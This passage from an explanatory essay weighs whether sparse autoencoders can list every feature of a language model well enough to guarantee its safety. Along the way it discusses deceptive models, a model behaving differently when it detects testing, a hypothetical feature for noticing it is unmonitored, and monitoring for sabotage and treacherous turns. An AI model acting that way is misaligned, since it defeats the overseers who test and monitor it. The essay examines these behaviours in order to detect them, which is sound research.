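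This objection applies more strongly to understanding a model than to listing its features. Enumerative safety doesn't require anyone to hold the whole list in mind. Nobody could remember 34 million labels, but at 100 bytes each they would take up 3.4 gigabytes, which is easy to search.

But those 3.4 gigabytes would summarise terabytes of weights, so the labels must leave out a lot. Hendrycks and Hiscott expect compression to lose the edge cases, where no simple rule gives the right answer, and note that risks often arise there. A label such as "bereavement" might describe nearly everything a feature does but miss the one context in which it does something else.

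The Stanford linguist Christopher Potts gives a general answer to this kind of pessimism in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). He points out that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists haven't given up. This is a good reason to keep trying, though a model that searches the web or runs other programs is no longer a closed system.

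Potts concedes that interpretability has not come close to making AI safe, and that most of the gains so far seem to have come from behavioural tests, changes to training and sound software design. His example is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions and, as far as the public knows, nobody found a circuit responsible.

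Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer top-down methods, which look for patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthen or suppress them. These methods might well make models more honest. But they don't replace the universal claim, because a researcher looking for honesty may never notice a danger that nobody thought to look for.

Supporters of interpretability made a similar complaint about Segerie's essay. Richard Ngo commented that people can rarely foresee the uses of a breakthrough, and asked how Galileo could have justified astronomy on practical grounds. Segerie replied that this argument would justify any research at all. Segerie had quoted Hubinger on how hard it is to detect deception with interpretability, but Hubinger commented that he expected the other methods to be even harder. He was also surprised that Segerie had not dealt with unknown unknowns. Segerie later became more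 hopeful, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, but still saw big problems with them. Someone could accept all of Ngo's and Hubinger's reasons for pursuing the research and still doubt all five premises.

### Inputs that nobody sampled

Elhage and colleagues hoped that a list of features would apply to every input. But researchers learn the features from a sample of text and label them from an even smaller one. A feature that looks simple on the sampled text may do something else on other text.

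Hendrycks and Hiscott give two examples from older methods. In 2021, researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but on a different dataset the same neuron responded most strongly to other kinds of sentences. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months tracing a group of components involved in one task in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Those components performed worse when the format of the task changed slightly, so other parts of the model were presumably involved too. Neither case involved a sparse autoencoder, but an explanation based on a feature's most active examples could also fail on different data.

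A plan might not exist until the right situation comes up. In a passage that Segerie quotes, Hubinger compares a deceptive model to a robot that cleans a factory. Just as the robot doesn't need a plan for ending up in a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power doesn't need a plan for doing so. An inspector could correctly find no plan and still be wrong about what the model would do if the chance arose. The list would include the model's general-purpose planning features, but so would the list for a harmless model.

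If the list is reliable only on text like the samples, researchers can make claims only about a distribution of inputs, as with testing. They would still know more than testers do, since the list might show why a model passed a test. For example, if they saw that a model refused a request because it detected that it was being tested, they would know not to rely on the refusal.

### A claim with fewer assumptions

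Anthropic's sketch of a safety case does without these premises and aims for a much weaker conclusion. It says that a mathematical guarantee that an AI system is safe in the real world is "probably infeasible", and aims instead to bound the probability of catastrophe. It also does not assume that the features found by a sparse autoencoder are the model's real parts.

The hypothetical developers in the sketch start from a list of human concepts related to sabotage, such as secret agendas. They look for matching features in every layer, using automated labels and experiments that push the model towards misbehaviour. They then monitor those features while the model is in use. The session ends if a high-concern feature, such as the intent to carry out a harmful plan, becomes active. If this happens more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one. They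 never use the features in training, because that could teach the model to misbehave without activating them.

The developers test the monitoring on three "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made to misbehave. Some of the features of concern should be active every time these models misbehave, and switching those features off should prevent the misbehaviour. This test doesn't need a complete list, and it partly answers the combination problem, since a detector may work even if nobody knows how the behaviour arises. If the test succeeded, the developers would claim that their monitoring catches seriously harmful reasoning "with high probability".

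The sketch describes experiments its author hoped would work, not results, and Anthropic did not think it fully dealt with the risk of sabotage. Its conclusion also depends on the three model organisms accurately representing whatever might go wrong in a real model. A complete list was attractive partly because it might have revealed a danger nobody had imagined, and developers can't build a model organism for a danger they haven't imagined.

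## Why did the goal look reachable between 2022 and 2024?

In 2022, Elhage and colleagues expected every way of overcoming superposition to be very difficult for large language models. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were using sparse autoencoders with up to tens of millions of latents to search trained models for feature directions. The results from those two years made it seem more likely that enough engineers and computing power could produce a complete list of features.

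### Known features in artificial data

The first encouraging result came in December 2022 from Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge at Conjecture, an AI safety company. For their interim report *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, they made artificial activations by adding together a few known directions at a time. There were twice as many directions as dimensions, some directions were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. They then trained an SAE on the activations and checked whether its dictionary contained the original directions.

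Their measure finds the closest dictionary direction $d_j$ to each true feature $f_i$ and averages the similarities over all $n$ true features:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_j \cos(f_i, d_j)$$

A score of 1 means that the dictionary contains every true feature. Extra entries don't lower the score, so it measures only completeness.

The SAE recovered the true features almost completely, as long as the sparsity penalty stayed within a nearly tenfold range. This slightly surprised Conjecture's researchers, who had thought an SAE might well rebuild the activations accurately while learning the wrong directions. Recovery was also nearly complete with dictionaries up to eight times larger than the true number of features.

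That last result made enumeration look more feasible, because it seemed safe to overestimate the number of features. Not knowing that number had been the hardest problem with searching a finished model. The experiments also suggested two ways to tell when a dictionary was big enough. In the artificial data, surplus latents tended to "die", meaning they stopped activating on any input. And because there was only one correct set of features to find but many ways to get it wrong, two dictionaries that were both large enough would agree with each other.

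The researchers then tried a real language model, a small six-layer one they had trained on Wikipedia, and neither sign appeared. No latents died even in the largest dictionaries, and dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different features. If the absence of dead latents meant the dictionaries were still too small, the model had more than 100,000 features in a 256-dimensional space, or about 390 per dimension. Conjecture called this very weak evidence but warned that, if the estimate was right, extracting the features of the largest models might cost more than training those models.

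Sharkey later regretted publishing the number because many people read too much into it. He strongly suspected that the SAEs hadn't been trained long enough. If so, their failure on real activations was not a reason to give up. However, their success on artificial activations came on a fairly easy test, with two features per dimension instead of the 32 in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

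### Two small steps into real language models

Cunningham and colleagues, whose project Sharkey supervised, studied two open models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, which have 70 million and 410 million parameters. They focused mainly on the residual stream, the running total that each layer of a model reads from and adds to. It has 512 dimensions in the smaller model and 1,024 in the larger.

The true features of these models weren't known, so they tested whether the latents were easier to explain than the alternatives. They labelled the latents with OpenAI's automated method and scored each label by the correlation between the activity predicted from it and the actual activity. They compared 150 latents, from a dictionary with twice as many latents as dimensions, with single dimensions, random directions and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component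 analysis (ICA). PCA looks for the directions along which activations vary most, and ICA looks for directions whose values are statistically independent. In their standard forms, neither method finds more directions than there are dimensions, so neither could list all the features of a model that uses superposition.

The latents did far better than the alternatives in the early layers, but their scores were still modest. The first five latents in one layer's dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19, and the one with the negative score was described as "actions performed by a subject or object". The advantage shrank deeper in the model. ICA had caught up by layer 4, and the SAE offered minimal improvement in the final layer. Cunningham and colleagues suggested that SAEs might work less well in later layers, or that the labelling method might work poorly there because later features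 are often best explained by their effect on the output. Either problem would make it harder to produce a complete list with correct labels, though the second is easier to fix.

A second experiment tested whether the latents affected the model's behaviour. Pythia-410M had to finish sentences like "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", where the answer is Bob. The researchers ran the model on a version with another name, such as Vanessa, in place of Bob, and saved the values of its latents. They then ran the original sentence with a few latents set to the saved values, and measured how close the model's predictions came to those for the Vanessa version. Over 50 examples, they needed to change fewer latents than PCA components to get equally close, and the changes to the activations were smaller. This was better evidence than the labels, since a direction can be easy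 to describe even if the model doesn't use it.

Cunningham and colleagues concluded that a "scalable, unsupervised method" could resolve superposition in language models. They had tested it only on models of up to 410 million parameters, so its scalability was still mostly a prediction.

Bricken and colleagues followed in October 2023 with a much more thorough study of a smaller model, a transformer that had one layer with 512 neurons. They described it as in some sense "the simplest language model we profoundly don't understand". They trained their SAEs on 8 billion activations and focused on a dictionary with 4,096 latents.

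*Towards Monosemanticity* tried more powerful dictionary learning methods but chose a sparse autoencoder (SAE), partly because it was weaker. The SAE could handle very large datasets, and a stronger method might have recovered features from the activations that the model itself couldn't read. An SAE's encoder does roughly the kind of computation that a layer of the model does, so the model can probably use the features the SAE finds. This matters for safety because a list padded with directions the model never uses would waste an inspector's time and could cause false alarms.

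A person rated latents and neurons without knowing which were which and gave the latents much higher scores, as did an automated test like the one used on Pythia. Individual latents responded to DNA sequences, Hebrew text or statements about nutrition, and most of these patterns were not visible in any single neuron. Artificially activating a latent changed the model's output in predictable ways. Separately trained models learned largely the same features, which supported Olah's hope that researchers could carry their work over from one model to the next.

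Bricken and colleagues claimed less than the reception of their work might suggest. They studied a few latents closely as an "existence proof", argued that the typical latent was interpretable, and said that together the latents explained a non-trivial part of the layer. They took no position on whether models are fundamentally composed of features or features are just a convenient description.

### "Engineering rather than science"

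Anthropic was bolder in *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, the announcement that accompanied the study. It said that, for the first time, it felt the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models was "engineering rather than science".

The doubts of 2022 were scientific, since nobody knew whether the features could be found at all or how to recognise a complete list of them. If the remaining obstacle was engineering, gaps in the list meant only that the dictionary was too small or the training too short, and a laboratory could fix both by spending more.

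Anthropic acted on this view. By the January 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates*, a series of informal research notes, its interpretability team had tried SAEs on an eight-layer model and then on models with billions of parameters. Many latents in the larger models each responded to the same concept, such as uniqueness, in many languages. The team said its recent dictionary learning results had shaped its priorities for the coming months, and Templeton and colleagues later wrote that scaling SAEs had been a major priority since October 2023.

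The team was more cautious about the science in its January notes. Before turning to language models, it had trained SAEs on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, hoping to find a point at which adding more latents suddenly stopped helping. That would have suggested how many features there were, but the team found no such point. In its newer work, it wrote, it was still finding interpretable features without clear evidence that these were the true ones or that it had "found all of them". By then, though, the notes described features that were useful for understanding a model, and the team could pursue those without knowing whether they were the true features or a complete set.

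Some of the obstacles were engineering problems. *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024) describes how Anthropic dealt with one of them, shuffling training data. An SAE can learn false patterns from the order in which it receives activations, so researchers have to shuffle them first. Anthropic had 100 billion activations of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes, far more than would fit in one computer's memory. In the team's first system, each machine read the entire dataset and wrote out its share of the shuffled data, which eventually took days. The replacement distributed the data randomly among files, then shuffled each file separately, repeating the split if the files were still too large. Each split made the remaining shuffles about 100 times smaller, and the team no longer had to think about the problem.

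The post was a recruitment notice for engineers, so it focused on problems that engineers could solve. It also described how the team, unsure at first whether SAEs would work, grew more confident and invested in bigger experiments as the smaller ones succeeded. This decision mattered a great deal because the field was so small. Anthropic (2024) estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time positions in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how networks compute their outputs, and that 17 of them were on its own team.

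Other groups also focused on SAEs. In April 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. The sceptical opening statement of a published debate, *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, called the field's work very far from useful, largely because it explained little of models' performance, but described the dictionary-learning results as a positive surprise.

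### Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The largest test came in May 2024, when Templeton and colleagues applied SAEs to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on activations from the middle layer, where they expected to find abstract features.

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) reports smaller training runs, done before the largest one, that varied the dictionary size and length of training. The lowest achievable loss fell smoothly with more computing power, approximately following a power law, so researchers could calculate in advance how to divide a computing budget between a larger dictionary and longer training. The paper also found a systematic relationship between how often a concept occurs and how large a dictionary must be before a latent for it appears. These regularities made progress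 look predictable, with larger dictionaries giving lower losses and reaching rarer concepts.

The latents were more impressive than those from small models. The best known was active on references to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, even though the SAE had been trained only on text. Another responded to transport infrastructure, including trains, tunnels, ferries and wormholes. Templeton and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, rate how well about 1,000 activations of each of four latents matched the latent's description, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched very well, but weak ones matched less closely. For example, the bridge latent also responded weakly to other San Francisco landmarks. The researchers had picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the scores don't describe a typical latent.

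For safety researchers, the most exciting latents concerned deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, security flaws in code and dangerous content such as how to make biological weapons. Templeton and colleagues changed the values of such latents and found that the model's output changed to match. This technique, called steering, suggested that developers might one day use latents to control a model as well as to monitor it.

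The researchers warned against reading too much into the existence of these latents, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. The 2022 plan required showing that deception features took no part in the circuits of concern, which a dictionary for one layer couldn't do.

About two weeks later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI described an SAE with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens, taken from a layer five-sixths of the way through the model. Their work on dead latents, which use computing power but contribute nothing, supported the engineering view most directly. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and trained dead latents to account for what the others had missed. This cut the dead share of their largest dictionary to 7 percent, leaving about 15 million working latents. Anthropic's largest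 dictionary was twice the size, but about 65 percent of it was dead, leaving roughly 12 million.

Gao and colleagues also tested whether larger dictionaries did better on measures that matter more than loss. They collected 61 yes-or-no classification tasks on properties they expected a good dictionary to capture, such as a text's language or sentiment, and checked how well the best single latent did on each. They also measured how easily simple patterns of text could explain the latents, and whether removing one latent affected only a few of the model's predictions. The scores generally improved with dictionary size. But the classification tasks could test only for features somebody had thought of, so they couldn't show how many unexpected ones were missing.

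Their scaling law for GPT-4 gives the reconstruction error $L$ as a fraction of the variance in the activations. With 32 latents active on each token, it works out at roughly:

$$L(n) \approx 1.5\,n^{-0.16} + 0.20$$

where $n$ is the number of latents. Doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 11 percent, and halving that term takes about 70 times as many latents. The second term doesn't shrink however large the dictionary becomes, though it is smaller when more latents are active. The improvement was real and predictable, but slow.

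Training larger dictionaries also took much more compute. The number of tokens needed to finish training an SAE grew roughly as $n^{0.65}$, where $n$ is the number of latents, and training compute is proportional to the number of latents times the number of tokens. If the trend continued, a dictionary ten times larger would need about 45 times as much compute, and one a hundred times larger about 2,000 times as much. Larger language models also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error. A complete list might therefore require too much compute to make, even if the remaining problems were only engineering ones.

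Anthropic and OpenAI had each built their huge dictionaries for a single layer, but a guarantee would have to cover the whole model. In August 2024, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, by Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, provided SAEs for every layer of the 2-billion and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, an open model, and for some layers of the 27-billion-parameter version. Anyone could download the more than 400 SAEs. Training them had been too expensive for most researchers outside industry, and the team hoped that sharing them would make more ambitious safety research easier.

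### Hopes for a full list and hopes for useful tools

Monitoring a model for deception requires only a reliable feature for deception, but guaranteeing that the model is safe requires a complete list of its features. Better sparse autoencoders helped with both, so people could be enthusiastic about the same results for different reasons.

Some researchers hoped for something close to a complete list, including Cunningham and colleagues, who called it an "ambitious dream". Conjecture thought in 2022 that it would probably become possible to identify the true features of small language models, "insofar as they exist". Bricken and colleagues saw no way to "understand, search or enumerate" a model's internal states without first breaking them into independent parts. Gao and colleagues said that SAEs would need to be very large "to recover all relevant features", but didn't say which features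 are relevant or how to tell when all of them had been found.

Most of the stated hopes were for tools. Bricken and colleagues listed six uses for a good set of features, including monitoring a feature, changing the model's behaviour, and designing inputs that activate a feature. Each of these needs only the feature in question. In its announcement, Anthropic hoped to "monitor and steer model behavior from the inside", and Gao and colleagues wanted features that would be useful in applications. None of the groups claimed to have a complete list of features or gave a date by which they expected one.

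The case that the goal was reachable therefore depended on extrapolating from three results. SAEs could recover all the features in artificial data, they found convincing features in real models, and they kept improving as they grew. But researchers could measure completeness only in the artificial data. A falling loss on GPT-4 meant that an SAE was rebuilding activations more accurately, but it didn't measure what share of GPT-4's features the SAE had found.

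Olah was still hopeful in the July issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). A year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important problem, but he thought researchers had since made very significant progress on it. He saw five more hurdles to understanding a network mechanistically, but also "a lot of cause for optimism", since researchers could work on them in parallel. In the same issue, he wondered whether most of a model's features might be too rare for any SAE to find.

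## How much of a model did the lists leave out?

Nobody knows how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has, so researchers can't calculate what percentage of them a dictionary contains. But they can pick a concept the model evidently represents and check whether the dictionary has a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues did this in 2024 with the same dictionaries that had made a complete list seem achievable, and found large gaps.

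### London boroughs and rare concepts

They gave the model a prompt that named something, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded the five latents most active on the last token. Sonnet wrote a label for each latent, and a person judged whether any label was specifically about that thing. A label about mid-20th-century physicists such as Feynman failed, but one about mid-20th-century physicists and especially Feynman barely passed.

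Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked and name tens of streets in many of them. But in their largest dictionary, the researchers found latents for only about 60 percent of the 32 boroughs, leaving about 13 without one.

An SAE can retain information about a concept without having a latent for it. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The SAE could use them to rebuild the activations, but someone reading the labels one at a time would never come across New York City. A dangerous concept could be missing from the labels in the same way.

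They then looked at which concepts had latents, using 100 to 200 chemical elements, cities, animals and foods from each category. The best predictor was how often the concept's name appeared in text like the training data. For each of the three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having its own latent at a frequency $f$ of roughly:

$$f \approx \frac{1}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of working latents. The largest dictionary had about 12 million, so a concept needed to come up about once in 12 million tokens. For a concept that comes up once in a billion tokens, researchers should expect to need about a billion working latents. The pattern was similar across all four categories, but the researchers had chosen concepts with a single unambiguous name. It may not hold for something like an intent to deceive, which has no fixed wording to count.

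Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of a full list, even for the one layer they had studied. They wrote that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computing power than training the model had. If an SAE needs a fixed number of examples of each feature to learn it, the training data must grow in proportion to the number of latents, so the computing power required grows with the square of that number. Going from their 12 million working latents to a billion, an 83-fold increase, would then take about 6,900 times as much computing power for a single layer. They concluded that the field needed significantly more efficient algorithms.

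A separate dictionary for every layer might still not be enough. The researchers suspected that large models spread many features across several layers, so someone looking at one layer would see only part of such a feature.

### GPT-4 with a tenth of its training

Gao and colleagues measured what their 16-million-latent SAE missed by how much it worsened GPT-4's predictions. They replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstructions and ran the rest of the model as usual. A perfect reconstruction would have made no difference, but with this one, GPT-4 predicted the next token about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

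The same SAE scores 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares how much the model's loss rises when it uses the reconstruction with how much it rises when every activation in the layer is set to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the loss is normally 2 and rises to 12 when the activations are zero. A reconstruction that gives a loss of 2.18 has then recovered 98.2 percent of the difference. Zeroing the activations ruins the model, so even a poor reconstruction gets a high score, which is why Gao and colleagues preferred the comparison with training compute.

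The compute comparison does not show that the SAE missed 90 percent of GPT-4's features. Extra training compute brings smaller and smaller improvements in prediction, so a modest loss of accuracy can correspond to a large amount of compute. The measure also averages over ordinary text, where a feature active once in a billion tokens has almost no effect on the score.

The researchers also ran a stricter test on GPT-2 that counted only what they could explain. They wrote simple text patterns to describe when each latent was active, used the patterns to predict the latents' values, and rebuilt the activations from those predictions. This explained more of the model than pairs of adjacent tokens do, though that is a weak baseline. They chose simple patterns to save compute, and better explanations would presumably recover more.

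### A feature active once in a billion tokens

Rare features are hard to find partly because they seldom appear in an SAE's training data. The expected numbers below assume that each feature is active at random in a sample of 8 billion tokens, about as many as Anthropic's researchers used for their one-layer model in 2023.

| Feature is active once in | Expected appearances in 8 billion tokens | Chance of no appearance |
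|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 8,000 | Practically zero |
| 1 billion tokens | 8 | 0.03% |
| 10 billion tokens | 0.8 | 45% |
| 100 billion tokens | 0.08 | 92% |

Eight examples are very few for learning a direction in a space with thousands of dimensions. The 40 billion tokens that Gao and colleagues used for GPT-4 would raise the number of examples only to 40.

Training also favours common features. The loss is an average over all tokens, so an error that occurs once in a billion tokens adds a thousandth as much to it as an equal error that occurs once in a million. When the dictionary has too few latents to cover every feature, training leaves out the rare ones.

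Even if a latent learned a very rare feature, researchers would probably count it as a failure. Both Anthropic and OpenAI treated a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. A latent that detects a feature occurring once in a billion tokens would almost always meet that definition, and OpenAI's method of reviving dead latents could then train it away from that feature.

Rare features matter because they could be harmful. Suppose a model has a feature for noticing that nobody is monitoring it, which is active once in a billion tokens. If people have a billion conversations with the model, averaging 1,000 tokens each, the feature will be active about 1,000 times. The feature could also be far more common in use than in the sample. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text that included none of the formatted conversations used to turn Sonnet into an assistant, and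 Gao and colleagues used passages of only 64 tokens, which they thought might be too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

Anthropic's dictionaries did contain latents for treacherous turns and for biding one's time. People write about betrayal often enough for an SAE to learn such latents, and one passage that activates the treacherous-turn latent describes a bait-and-switch by a company's buyer. A model planning its own betrayal might use the same feature or a much rarer one. Rarity is a serious obstacle to finding dangers that nobody has thought of. It is less of an obstacle when researchers suspect a particular danger, because they can write examples of it and see what becomes active.

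### Two kinds of dark matter

In Anthropic's July 2024 research notes, Olah estimated how many rare features Claude might have. His team had found about 13 million features, including some for San Francisco's neighbourhoods. But Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah thought each neighbourhood had at least a hundred such places, which suggested at least a hundred times as many features, or more than a billion.

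Olah compared these unseen features to dark matter, which astronomers can detect only through its effect on visible matter. They might be the vast majority of a network's features, and those below some frequency might be impossible to find without a major breakthrough. The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature, though the model might represent some shops by combining other features, as in the New York example. Olah also considered features less important if they were rare, which is reasonable when the goal is to explain most of what a model does but not when someone needs a guarantee.

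Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, used the same name for the part of an activation that an SAE fails to rebuild. They wanted to know whether it was simply made of features that a larger dictionary would find. Using SAEs for the open models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, they split the reconstruction error into two parts:

$$h - \hat{h} = Bh + r$$

Here $B$ is the matrix that best predicts the error from the original activation, and $r$ is the part of the error that $Bh$ does not predict. If the SAE did not learn certain directions, a matrix can pick out the activation along them, so the missing features should show up mostly in $Bh$. The matrix predicted 15 to 72 percent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE.

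Larger dictionaries had smaller errors. But in the middle layers, with the number of active latents held fixed, nearly all of the reduction was in $Bh$, and $r$ stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew more than tenfold. In some other layers, $r$ shrank a little. Engels and colleagues suggest that the trend in the middle layers will continue, in which case part of the activation would remain unexplained however many latents researchers added. Gao and colleagues' scaling law for GPT-4 has a constant term with the same implication, and that term prompted this study.

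Several further experiments support the idea that $r$ consists of more than undiscovered features. When Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the one trained on $r$ left about 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for $Bh$, and its latents were somewhat harder to interpret. Both differences are modest. A more powerful way of choosing the latents' values reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed $r$, so a weak encoder is probably not the main cause of $r$.

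The model evidently uses some of $r$, so an inspector can't ignore it as noise. When the researchers added each part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part. Rare features could go on a list once someone found them, but nobody knows what entries, if any, would cover $r$.

### Latents that miss their own concept

A list can also be unreliable about the concepts it does contain. If a latent labelled "deception" is inactive during some deceptions, an inspector who relies on it will miss those cases.

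Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied a case with a known answer, the first letter of a word. In one SAE for the small model Gemma 2 2B, a latent was active on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". Gemma could still spell "short", and a linear probe could still detect the S in the model's activations.

The information was in another latent, which was active on variants of the word "short". This latent's direction had only about a fifth as large a component along the "starts with S" direction as the main latent's, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed about as much of that direction to the activation. When the researchers set it to zero, the model's preference for answering S fell sharply. The effect disappeared when they repeated the experiment after removing the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction.

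The sparsity penalty causes this problem, called feature absorption. Suppose the features "starts with S" and "short" have directions at right angles, and each has strength 1 when active. The word "short" starts with S, so both features are active on it. An SAE could learn a separate latent for each feature, or it could give the "short" latent a direction halfway between the two and leave the "starts with S" latent off on that word.

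| Token | Separate latents: S, "short" | Total activity | With absorption: S, "short" | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "snake" | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| "short" | 1, 1 | 2 | 0, 1.41 | 1.41 |

Both dictionaries rebuild both activations perfectly, but the one with absorption has a lower penalty. It also needs one active latent instead of two for "short", so designs that limit the number of active latents favor it too. In the earlier example of three features arranged in a triangle, the penalty led the SAE to the true directions, but here it leads the SAE away from them, even though the features are sparse and each has its own direction.

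Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four features. The SAE recovered all four perfectly when they were independent, but absorption appeared when one feature could be active only if another was. They then found absorption in every SAE they tested on real language models, including hundreds of publicly available SAEs. Changing the dictionary size or the number of active latents did not solve the problem, and no SAE matched the linear probe at identifying first letters.

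Failing to detect a word's first letter is harmless, but many concepts that matter for safety also have more specific versions. A latent for deception could miss deception in salary negotiations because a latent for salary negotiations had absorbed that case. Someone inspecting both latents would see reasonable labels and no sign of the gap.

Anthropic's researchers found signs of a wider problem in their own best-known latents. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to several concepts, and checked whether the matching latents were active. The latents for brain science, transport infrastructure and tourist attractions were inactive in most passages on their subjects, even those rated highly relevant. For example, the brain-science latent did not respond to a passage about nerve fibres failing to grow through scar tissue. Other latents covered some of the missed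 passages, and one that responded to the history of tourist attractions was active in all the passages most relevant to that subject, so the labels may have been too broad, rather than the latents defective.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoided this ambiguity by not using labels. They collected 15 passages that activated a latent and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new ones like them. The latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it. If the examples all mention watermelons, new sentences about watermelons should activate the latent too.

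In a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million latents, most latents had high sensitivity. But of the 1,347 that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less. Flaws in the new passages did not explain these low scores. People judged 79 percent of a sample of passages that had failed to activate the latents to be indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83 percent of passages that had activated them.

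Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 for dictionaries with about 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with about a million. These averages are probably too favourable to the large dictionaries, because Tian and colleagues had to leave out latents with fewer than 15 examples in 2 million tokens and those that stopped responding when the examples were shortened. This excluded 51 percent of the latents at the smaller size and 79 percent at the larger one. A complete list would need dictionaries far larger than these, and most of the extra latents would be too rare to test this way.

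### Nested dictionaries

Absorption turned out to be easier to reduce than some researchers had feared. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, introduced a design named after Russian nesting dolls. It puts small dictionaries inside larger ones and requires each to rebuild the activation without help from the latents outside it. Apart from a term that deals with dead latents, the loss is:

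$$L = \sum_{m} \|h - \hat{h}_m\|^2$$

where $\hat{h}_m$ is the reconstruction from the first $m$ latents, and the sum runs over several sizes $m$.

For example, a small dictionary might have room for a "starts with S" latent but not a "short" latent. It then has to use the S latent on "short" to reconstruct that part of the activation. The larger dictionary includes the same S latent, so it has much less to gain from keeping that latent off on "short", and its "short" latent can represent just what is specific to the word.

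In a toy model with a hierarchy of features, a standard SAE showed absorption, while the Matryoshka version recovered the true directions with little overlap. On Gemma 2 2B, with an average of 40 latents active per token, Bussmann and colleagues report that Matryoshka SAEs had significantly less absorption than standard SAEs but slightly less accurate reconstruction. Their performance on several practical tests also held steady or improved as the dictionaries grew, while that of other designs often got worse. Bussmann and colleagues took these results as a sign that other apparently fundamental problems with SAEs might also have simple solutions.

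That is a fair reason for optimism about absorption, but the nested design doesn't remove the other gaps. Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity fell as dictionary size grew for Matryoshka SAEs too. The design leaves slightly more of each activation unexplained, and it doesn't give an SAE any more examples of a rare feature. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that a second training run may not find the same features.

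## Are the listed features the model's own units?

The case for a safety guarantee depended on the assumption that a model's computation divides into a definite set of features and that the list records them. But an SAE will divide any set of activations into latents, whether or not the model computes with anything like them. A latent might reflect a pattern in the text that the model never uses, and a latent might be missing only because of how the SAE happened to divide the activations.

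Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe the canonical units researchers had hoped to find as unique (there is only one correct set), complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). A safety guarantee might be possible without atomicity, since an inspector could accept compound units as long as nothing was hidden in them. It is much harder to see how one could be possible without uniqueness and completeness.

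### Feature splitting and stitching

Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as ordinary characters. In a larger dictionary, three latents replaced it: one for letters in base64 text, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. This replacement of a broad latent with several narrower ones is called feature splitting. If splitting were the only effect of using a larger dictionary, a small dictionary would be complete but less detailed.

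Leask and colleagues tested this with a method they call stitching, which adds a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If the error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked, and they call it novel. If the error rises, the latent duplicates information the smaller SAE already had. Testing every combination would take too long, so for GPT-2 they counted a latent as novel if its direction had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every direction in the smaller SAE. This shortcut predicts the effect on the error fairly well.

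"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, and two for Gemma 2 2B. In the GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE with 768. One of these was active on "make sure". On tokens where it was active, the smaller SAE's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, while the larger SAE's error was 0.29 higher. The larger SAE's other 879 latents mostly represented the same information as the original 768, so enlarging the SAE both split existing latents and added new information.

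The researchers moved in steps from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and swapping groups of overlapping ones. On average, both kinds of change reduced the error. Stitching can show that a dictionary is incomplete by comparing it with a larger one, but it can't show that any dictionary is complete.

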